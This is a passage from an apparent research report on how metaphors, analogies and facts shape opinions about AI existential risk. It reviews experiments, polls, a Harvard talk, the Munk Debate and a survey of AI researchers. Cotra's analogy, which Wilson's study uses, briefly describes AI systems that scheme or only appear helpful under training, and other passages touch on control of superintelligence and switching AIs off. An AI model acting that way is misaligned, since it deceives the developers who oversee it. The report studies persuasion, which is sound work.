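Guests disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about values. The remaining disagreements were about definitions. The researchers see the central question as whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, or a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what they can foresee. The aircraft engine analogy illustrates the first view and the gorilla analogy the second.

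In one pair, both experts argued by analogy. LeCun used his turbojet to argue that steady improvement leads to safety. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, compared such control to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between the two men and classed three as roots: whether AI will improve gradually, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. They classed the clash of analogies as a consequence of the disagreement about gradual improvement. That classification is debatable, because Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve gradually and still deny that any system will stay free of faults forever. But it fits the general pattern, in which an analogy follows from a view of how AI works more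 than it produces that view.

In the debate about jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Optimists argued from the precedent of earlier machines, which destroyed jobs but led to new ones. Some pessimists replied that earlier machines are the wrong reference class because AI extends to thinking itself. Values seemed to matter more when guests discussed whether AI companions could replace human relationships, although the sample was too small to be sure.

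Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against summaries the models had written, so they would have missed anything the summaries left out. Fridman's guests are also an unusual group, mostly scientists and technologists, who may be more comfortable arguing about mechanisms than about their values. Koçak and colleagues point out that what people say in public may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. Even the debate about extinction involved values. A few guests saw nothing inherently threatening in a future of machines or human-machine hybrids, and no evidence about how AI works would settle a disagreement with them.

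## Experiments on metaphor, vividness and explanation

The podcast guests already had opinions when they chose their analogies, so we can't tell from their arguments how an analogy affects undecided people. Psychologists have tested this by randomly assigning groups to read versions of a text that differ only in one comparison. If the groups then answer differently, the cause is either the comparison or chance.

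### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime and murder figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police and jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. Most of the others proposed reforms to education or the economy.

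Changing a single word produced a similar gap. In a second experiment, 253 American adults read one of two reports that differed only in calling crime a "beast" or a "virus". Enforcement was favoured by 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus". The word had no effect when it wasn't applied to crime. People who gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word favoured enforcement about equally often (64% and 65%). This fits Gentner's view that people carry over a connected set of relations, since a reader has to think of crime as the beast before hunting and caging become relevant.

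The metaphor's position mattered too. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look into the police or prisons before making a recommendation. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. For example, the report mentioned the city's weakened "defense systems", which could mean walls against an animal or immunity to a disease.

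Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most. The great majority named the statistics, which were identical for everyone. The same two researchers reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the metaphor affected even people who couldn't remember it. Asking people what persuaded them is therefore a poor way to find out, and this is a reason for caution about Hinton's account of his own change of mind.

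### The replications

Without a group that read no metaphor, nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had made people more punitive, the virus metaphor had made them less so, or both. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version of the report that called crime a "problem". They also tested the report without its other metaphors, and in two of their four experiments they asked for participants' preferences before and after reading. Participants ranked five policies, as in the 2013 study, instead of writing their own.

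The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. The first three had about 250 participants each, which gave them less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the team ran a fourth with 1,026. They scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policies involved enforcement. The averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Reading about crime did shift people toward enforcement, whichever version they read. In the two experiments that measured this, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15.

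In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that opinions about one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had shifted. Steen's team had followed the earlier study in counting these programmes as enforcement. In that study, 35 people had rated them as leaning towards enforcement, but in 2014 a new group of 242 people rated them as leaning towards reform. With the programmes counted as reform, and data from the fourth experiment pooled with a new one, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement as their top policy. The new ratings were a legitimate reason for the change, but the result is weak evidence because the difference between the groups reverses under the old classification.

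Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without the ambiguous policy. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better education, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. The researchers tested whether people's choices matched their metaphor more than half the time. The choices matched in 54.4% of cases, which just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the groups directly gives weaker evidence, since the difference is 7.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8.5, so the true effect could be zero.

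The later data also undermine the 2011 paper's claim that a metaphor can divide people more than party politics does. In the original experiments, the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from other participants by about 8. In the two-policy experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times the one between the metaphors.

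Writers on AI still cite the original finding as established. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, does so when explaining why metaphors matter. In its data, people's metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent those metaphors make AI seem, predict about a fifth of the variation in trust. But people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so the correlation doesn't show that the metaphor affects trust.

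### Metaphor and vividness across many studies

Averaging dozens of experiments reduces the influence of any single disputed one. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, re-analysed 30 collections of experiments, each comparing two ways of writing a persuasive message. They expressed every difference as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if both versions persuade equally well. If half of all readers agree overall, an *r* of 0.07 means roughly 53.5% agree after the more persuasive version and 46.5% after the other.

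| Comparison | Results combined | Average *r* | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| metaphorical or literal | 91 | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| story or no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| vivid or plain | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| more or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Metaphors help on average, but very little. The first crime experiment corresponds to an *r* of about 0.18 and the two-policy experiment to about 0.08, so the later result is closer to what we would expect from other research. (The comparison is loose, because the crime experiments compared two metaphors with each other.) The last column gives the range in which 95% of future results should fall. For metaphor, this range extends well below zero, so in some studies the literal version will persuade more people. Of the 30 choices that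 O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, only two had a range entirely above zero: giving more evidence, and a sales trick in which the seller confuses the customer with an odd phrase just before making the pitch. They warn that even these averages may be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish small effects.

Two studies of vaccination suggest that metaphors may help people understand or repeat a message without making them agree with it. In *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* (2022), making an argument metaphorical affected how understandable people found it but had virtually no effect on whether they agreed. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles* (2024) compared literal answers to common questions about vaccines with answers built around extended metaphors. Attitudes to vaccines improved slightly in both groups, by about the same amount.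 But people who had read the metaphors wrote longer answers when asked what they would tell a friend. They also often reused the metaphors, so a comparison could spread widely without being especially convincing.

The evidence that vivid messages are more persuasive is weaker than their reputation suggests. A vivid message uses concrete details and colourful language to make a point that a plain message makes abstractly. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and found that most studies showed no advantage for vivid messages. Later studies raised the average to the 0.15 in the table, but with a very wide range. In 1993 Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found that vivid language could make a message less persuasive when people weren't paying close attention, apparently because it distracted them from the argument.

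Rebecca Collins and colleagues found in 1988 that colourful language didn't change participants' own judgements, but that participants expected it to persuade other people. The researchers suggested that people overrate vividness because they assume a message that holds attention also changes minds. Someone who hears Hinton's tiger cub comparison may make the same mistake and assume that, because it is memorable, it must be changing opinions.

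### Explanations that only feel informative

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, but Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, also tested specialists. They gave participants short descriptions of well-known psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble imagining what it's like not to know something. A bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know.

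In half the cases, the team added that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. This explained nothing, since every thought involves some part of the brain. The team tested whether participants would rate the explanation as more satisfying with this addition, on a scale from −3 to +3.

Adding neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to the 81 people with no training in the subject, especially when the explanation was bad. They rated bad explanations as slightly unsatisfying without the neuroscience (about −0.7) and slightly satisfying with it (about 0.2). They could still tell good explanations from bad.

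The 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course also rated bad explanations higher when neuroscience was added. They did the task at the start and end of the semester, and a few months of teaching made no noticeable difference. The 48 specialists, who had advanced training in neuroscience or a closely related field or were about to begin it, did not rate bad explanations higher when neuroscience was added, and they rated good explanations lower.

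So expertise protected people, but a little knowledge did not. The samples were small, particularly the class of 22. The specialists were also judging claims from their own field, and knew enough about the frontal lobe to see that mentioning it explained nothing here. The result doesn't show that they would have been equally hard to fool about economics.

Other researchers have since replicated the main finding. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found in a series of experiments with undergraduates that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, and more so than irrelevant social science or other natural science did. Emily Hopkins and colleagues (2016) found a broader effect, in which people preferred explanations that included irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological fact.

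The evidence that pictures of the brain persuade people is much weaker. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students rated the scientific reasoning in a news article more highly when it came with a brain scan. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that the picture had little or no effect. The sentence about the frontal lobe is persuasive even though it is less vivid than a picture, which suggests that people respond to what looks like a cause rather than to decoration.

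Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments on whether adding irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation seem better. They found a small but reliable effect that varied widely between studies. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they thought they understood, and weaker when they judged how convincing something was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. A person can therefore find an explanation more satisfying without becoming much more likely to believe its conclusion. Asking an audience whether an analogy "made sense" measures the kind of reaction that is easiest to inflate.

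### What happens when the facts are removed

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) started with a method of persuasion that worked and removed one part at a time. In a 2024 study, they had found that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost impossible to do with evidence. This could have been because the AI gave good counterarguments, seemed neutral, was friendly, or overwhelmed people with text.

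In the first of their new experiments, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 summarised the belief in a statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then talked with the model and rated the statement again. The average rating before the conversation was 81.8 among the 1,290 people whose answers the team analysed. The table gives the average fall in each version.

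| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just-the-Facts | told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | told the AI to keep its answers short | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Adversarial | presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
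| Overt | warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Abstracted Summary | left people's own evidence out of the statement | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief-First Rating | took the first rating before people gave their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No Facts | told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

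Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the baseline. Far fewer believers also ended up on the "false" side of the scale in that version, 5.7% compared with 16.5% in the baseline. Removing the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference. But the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect, so the friendly tone or the appearance of neutrality could still contribute a few points.

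A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation itself was necessary. A single message written for each person had most of the effect of a full conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and by 14.6 after the conversation, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

When the researchers told GPT-4 not to use facts, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims in the No Facts conversations, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Costello and colleagues also found that beliefs tended to change more when the AI's first message included facts, reasoned rebuttals or cited sources. Analogies and stories had no clear association with belief change in either direction.

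This is not a fair test of analogy in general. Many of the model's analogies were about how people come to hold false beliefs, and didn't explain anything about the conspiracy theory itself. The No Facts instruction also removed several things at once, including sources, precise details and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. But it does show that analogies and sympathy were poor substitutes for all of them combined.

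People who had changed their minds mostly said that the facts and logic had persuaded them. These reports deserve less weight because people in the crime experiments credited the statistics whichever metaphor they had read. The stronger evidence that facts mattered is that belief fell much less when the researchers removed them.

Factual claims can persuade people even when they are false. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on British political issues with almost 77,000 people, and found that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The popular conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* were mostly false, and plenty of accurate evidence against them already existed, so the most persuasive reply could also be honest. On other subjects, a long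 list of claims may persuade people who can't check them.

### What to expect about AI risk

None of these experiments was about AI risk, and apart from Weisberg's 48 specialists, nearly all the participants in the individual studies described here were students or members of the public. Many of the experiments measured which policy people preferred or how much they liked an explanation, rather than how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The results are therefore only a starting point for predicting how analogies affect expert opinion on AI risk.

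Changing the comparison in an otherwise identical text, for instance from gorillas to electricity, should have little effect on average. An *r* of 0.07 equals about 0.14 standard deviations. If people's credences in an existential catastrophe had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a metaphor with this average effect would move the mean by less than 3 points. Researchers would need around 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. They can recruit that many members of the public fairly easily, but would struggle to recruit that many AI researchers, so we could conclude very little from a small study of experts that found no effect of an analogy.

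An explanation that gives people relevant facts they didn't know should persuade them more. For example, Hinton's point that copies of a model can pool their weight changes is news to most lay people but not to machine-learning researchers. On this view, arguments about AI that rely on technical background would tend to move experts less than lay people, while arguments that report a new experiment would move the two groups more equally. But conspiracy theories are a favourable case for facts because they concern past events that investigators have examined, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about what superintelligent systems will do.

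Weisberg's results also suggest that AI researchers would spot an irrelevant remark about gradient descent more easily than one about natural selection. On natural selection, they may do no better than her students did. AI Impacts' poll of the public and a reading trial with AI researchers address this report's question more directly than any of the experiments on crime, vaccines or brains.

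## How lay audiences respond to arguments about AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of ten arguments for AI risk, or a control text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

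In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading one of the arguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and the average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points) after people read the argument. If the poll had 500 people, roughly 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If the arguments had no effect and everyone who changed their estimate was equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate is suggestive at best.

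In the first round, however, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 to seven would occur about one time in 80. Participants still often said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts attributes the decline to the counterarguments listed under each argument, because estimates rose overall in the rounds that left them out. But the pollsters didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

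If the counterarguments caused the result, a few lines of objection outweighed an argument that readers had just called compelling. The objections also came last and got no reply, and a poll taken right after reading may partly reflect which side's arguments came last. One commenter on the poll suggested answering each objection, and wondered whether that would just flip the result again.

### An argument about music

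The control text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it with the same sentence as the other texts, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Of the eleven texts, it was the third most compelling but the third worst at raising people's estimates.

A text about music, with no bearing on extinction, scored about as well as the serious arguments, which all averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Some readers may have meant that it was a good argument about music. The ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument for AI risk persuaded anyone. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

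The way people gave their answers also mattered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. A move from 23% to 26% on a slider doesn't necessarily mean that someone changed their mind. Buttons hid changes within a range, such as from 6% to 24%, yet people changed buttons about as often as they changed typed answers, which surprised the pollsters. Button users also gave lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. Many people apparently don't have a settled estimate on a subject this unfamiliar.

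The second-species argument ranked in the middle by how much it changed people's estimates, near the arguments about competent AI systems with bad goals and about human inferiority. The arguments about people with bad aims, catastrophic tools and the speed of change ranked highest, and all three concern familiar human processes getting out of control. The argument from expert opinion ranked lowest, although campaigners use it constantly. It included 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, so people who start at 11% or 24% would have to lower their estimates to match it.

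This ranking is fragile, however. With 500 people spread evenly over eleven texts, about 45 would have read the species argument. At the average rates, nine would have raised their answers and seven lowered them, so an argument could move several places in the ranking if two or three people answered differently. The poll can't show that the species comparison works better than the argument about black boxes, or worse than the one about speed.

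### A talk at Harvard

An hour-long talk might change people's views more than a few paragraphs of text. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's views at the start and end.

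The researchers asked attendees for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers to both surveys for 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. As in the poll, most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

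People who had heard less about the subject before changed their views more. The numbers of people in the table come from the percentages that Kestin and Soares report.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
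| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all about it, and went up.)

The pattern is what one would expect if people respond to information that is new to them. Someone who has read a lot about AI risk has probably already met Soares's argument and taken it into account. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event. People who were impressed by the talk might have concluded afterward that they had known little before it, which would produce some of the same pattern.

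The design doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of attending the talk. The Harvard audience answered the same question twice, about an hour apart, the second time in a room where a speaker had just argued for a high number. A control group could have answered twice with an unrelated talk in between, like the people in the conspiracy experiment who chatted about cats and dogs. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous, but they don't list the missing control group among the study's limitations.

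They do discuss self-selection, which was severe. Before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The audience's starting median was also ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Self-selection doesn't explain why answers rose during the evening, but people who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to persuasion. Forty people who answered the first survey have no matching second one, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the matched results would overstate the effect.

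The speaker is one of the study's two authors, so he has an interest in showing that his talk works. The paper discloses his role but doesn't list it as a limitation. His interest matters more for choices that other researchers might have made differently, such as omitting a control group and treating the changes as signs of good reasoning. It is no reason to doubt the figures, which are simple and consistent with one another.

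Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who moved, 29 went up and six went down, and the ratio compares a model that fits this split exactly with one in which both directions are equally likely:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

This is strong evidence that answers tended to rise, but it is not evidence about AI or about whether the answers should have risen.

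None of the ten people at "expert level" went up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing, a point Collier also makes. But only two of the ten went down, by about 20 points each on average. The absence of any rise isn't very informative either, because there would have been about an 8% chance of it even if each of the ten had been as likely to go up as someone who knew "a great deal". The ten also rated their own expertise, in answer to a question about how much they had heard or read of these arguments, so they may not have had any professional knowledge of AI.

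### What rising confidence can mean

People left the talk more confident in their estimates. On a five-point scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view", average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence tended to rise most in people whose estimates had also risen, with a correlation of 0.29. Kestin and Soares take this as additional evidence that people had updated their beliefs, because the talk left them with more clarity rather than more doubt.

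A rise in confidence is weak evidence that a listener learned something relevant. Learning would probably make her more confident, but so would simply enjoying a fluent speaker, so the likelihood ratio is not far from 1. Newcomers gained most in both confidence and estimated risk, which explains part of the correlation between the two. Controlling for familiarity lowers it from 0.29 to roughly 0.22. A good argument should sometimes make a person less confident, for instance by showing her that a question she thought was simple depends on several things she knows nothing about.

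There are circumstances in which discussion should raise both credence and confidence. Heinzelmann and Hartmann (2022), in *Deliberation and confidence change*, model a person who puts forward a claim to someone from whom she expects serious objections, and hears none. Leaving out some details of their model, suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of a serious objection. Her credence in the claim would be 40% if one came and 70% if none did. Her credence before the conversation is then

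0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52

If the conversation ends without a serious objection, she should raise her confidence in the claim from 52% to 70%. Heinzelmann and Hartmann show that, under fairly mild conditions, she should also think herself a more reliable judge of the claim than before.

The rise is reasonable only because she expected any good objection to come up. A member of the Harvard audience could have reasoned similarly, since Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. But Kestin had 35 minutes, and his role was to draw out Soares's case as well as to question it. A strong objection might easily have gone unmentioned, or received an answer that a critic with time to reply would have shown to be inadequate. The same model also implies that a listener who first heard a serious objection that evening should have lowered her credence unless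 Soares answered it well.

A better test would measure whether people's confidence depends on the quality of the argument they hear. Researchers could give half of an audience a sound argument and the other half a flawed but equally polished one, much as Weisberg's team did with explanations in psychology. If both halves became equally confident, that would suggest the presentation had persuaded them.

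### The Munk Debate

The audience at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 heard able speakers on both sides. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it doesn't.

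At the start 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, adds that 92% said they might change their minds. At the end the voting system apparently broke down, and the organisers asked people to vote by email instead. They first announced 61% to 39%, and their final count was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains votes wins. (Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives 4 points, and rounding probably explains the difference.)

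Even the direction of the change is uncertain, because opponents may have been slightly more likely than supporters to answer the email vote. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents answered the email, the result would be 335 to 188, or 64% to 36%, which matches the final count. Nobody has published how many people answered.

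When Munk Debates (2023) announced an article about the event, it stated that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But the two vote totals show only the net change. A 3-point swing could mean that 3% of people switched from yes to no, or that 20% did so while 17% switched the other way. To know how many people changed their minds, the organisers would have needed to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

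A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record most changes in credence. Tegmark put the risk at more than 10% and thought that was high enough for concern, so a listener who agreed with him would vote yes at a credence of 15%. Someone whose credence fell from 40% to 15% could therefore have voted yes both times. Another listener, whose credence barely moved, might have changed her vote because she crossed her own threshold for calling something a threat. Partisans who know how the contest is scored can also inflate their side's gain by voting against it at the start and for it at the end.

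A hall vote shows roughly where an audience stands, and can reveal a large shift in opinion if everyone votes both before and after the debate. This vote suggests that four well-known experts debating in front of a willing audience produced no large net shift, but it doesn't show that either side had better arguments.

Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, had expected them to win easily and speculated about why they hadn't. He thought Mitchell's dismissal of the danger made LeCun seem moderate by comparison. He also thought everyone was familiar with LeCun and Mitchell's point that people have always feared new technology, while Bengio and Tegmark's arguments took effort to follow. One commenter on his post had moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell made only points he already knew and agreed with. The same reason most likely explains the Harvard pattern,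 though the commenter is a single case.

### Experiments with random assignment

None of these three cases isolates the effect of an analogy. Soares and the debaters made many points, only some of which were comparisons. The species argument in the AI Impacts poll rests on an analogy, but the poll included no version without it. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to different texts, so differences between the groups at least can't be explained by who chose to listen.

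The largest of these studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested the effect of news headlines in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale and wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

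This is much better evidence than the Harvard survey provides that reading about AI risk changes people's answers. But the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and a person can think AI is capable of causing a problem without expecting it to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after their first study. They were mainly testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does.

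In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a comparison, because they changed the wording and kept the content. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems in human terms and the other avoided such terms, so some participants read that nobody understands "how they think" and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little difference. With the two technologies pooled, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and were inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI would match human teachers.

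Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which included a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence that their view of AI's effect on society changed is very strong, with a Bayes factor (a form of likelihood ratio) of about 147,000. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the question closest to existential catastrophe. The finding on safety testing is also less reliable than it appears, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If people tended to answer the later questions more doubtfully, their faith in testing would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

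Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style, which fits the small average effect of metaphor in earlier research. However, a full analogy might have a larger effect, because asking readers to imagine themselves as gorillas goes much further than calling a program's output "thinking".

People may also change their beliefs without wanting to act on them. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. The researchers are campaigners looking for ways to mobilise the public. Their method measures which messages people prefer, and preference was a poor guide to belief in the case of the music argument.

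Only Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, compared an extended analogy with other kinds of argument. He gave 100 people one of four short texts, with about 25 people per text. In the analogy, which came from Ajeya Cotra, the reader is an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some only want to please and some are scheming, and the child can't tell them apart. In the same way, developers may be unable to tell why a very capable AI system behaves well. Wilson then asked whether the text had changed people's concern about catastrophic risks, scoring the answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

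| Text | Average change in concern |
|---|---|
| Story about gradually losing control | 1.88 |
| Experts' opinions | 1.52 |
| Analogy of the eight-year-old | 1.36 |
| AI taking its goals literally | 1.24 |

The differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.179). Wilson would have needed about 55 people per text to have a good chance of detecting true differences of the size he observed. The averages are also probably too high. Wilson had no control group, a fifth of the participants were his friends and family, and the form had three options for becoming more concerned but only one for becoming less concerned. He also asked people to judge how much their own minds had changed, which participants in the crime experiments did badly. A larger study would still not show how much the analogy contributed, because Wilson's text also explains in plain terms how AI training could reward a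 system that only appears to be helpful.

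## How AI researchers respond to arguments about AI risk

Most people in the trials described so far were members of the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a similar trial with 111 people who work in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is.) Field counted people as experts if they had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for a year, a fairly low bar. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the participants were academics.

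### A few minutes of reading

Field asked participants how much they agreed with nine statements, gave each a random one of four short passages to read, and then asked again. One passage came from a 2014 piece by Stuart Russell about the danger that a very capable machine will do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Another came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies. The most vivid came from *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The baseline was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention existential risk or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

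The table gives the answers before the reading. Averages run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
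| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
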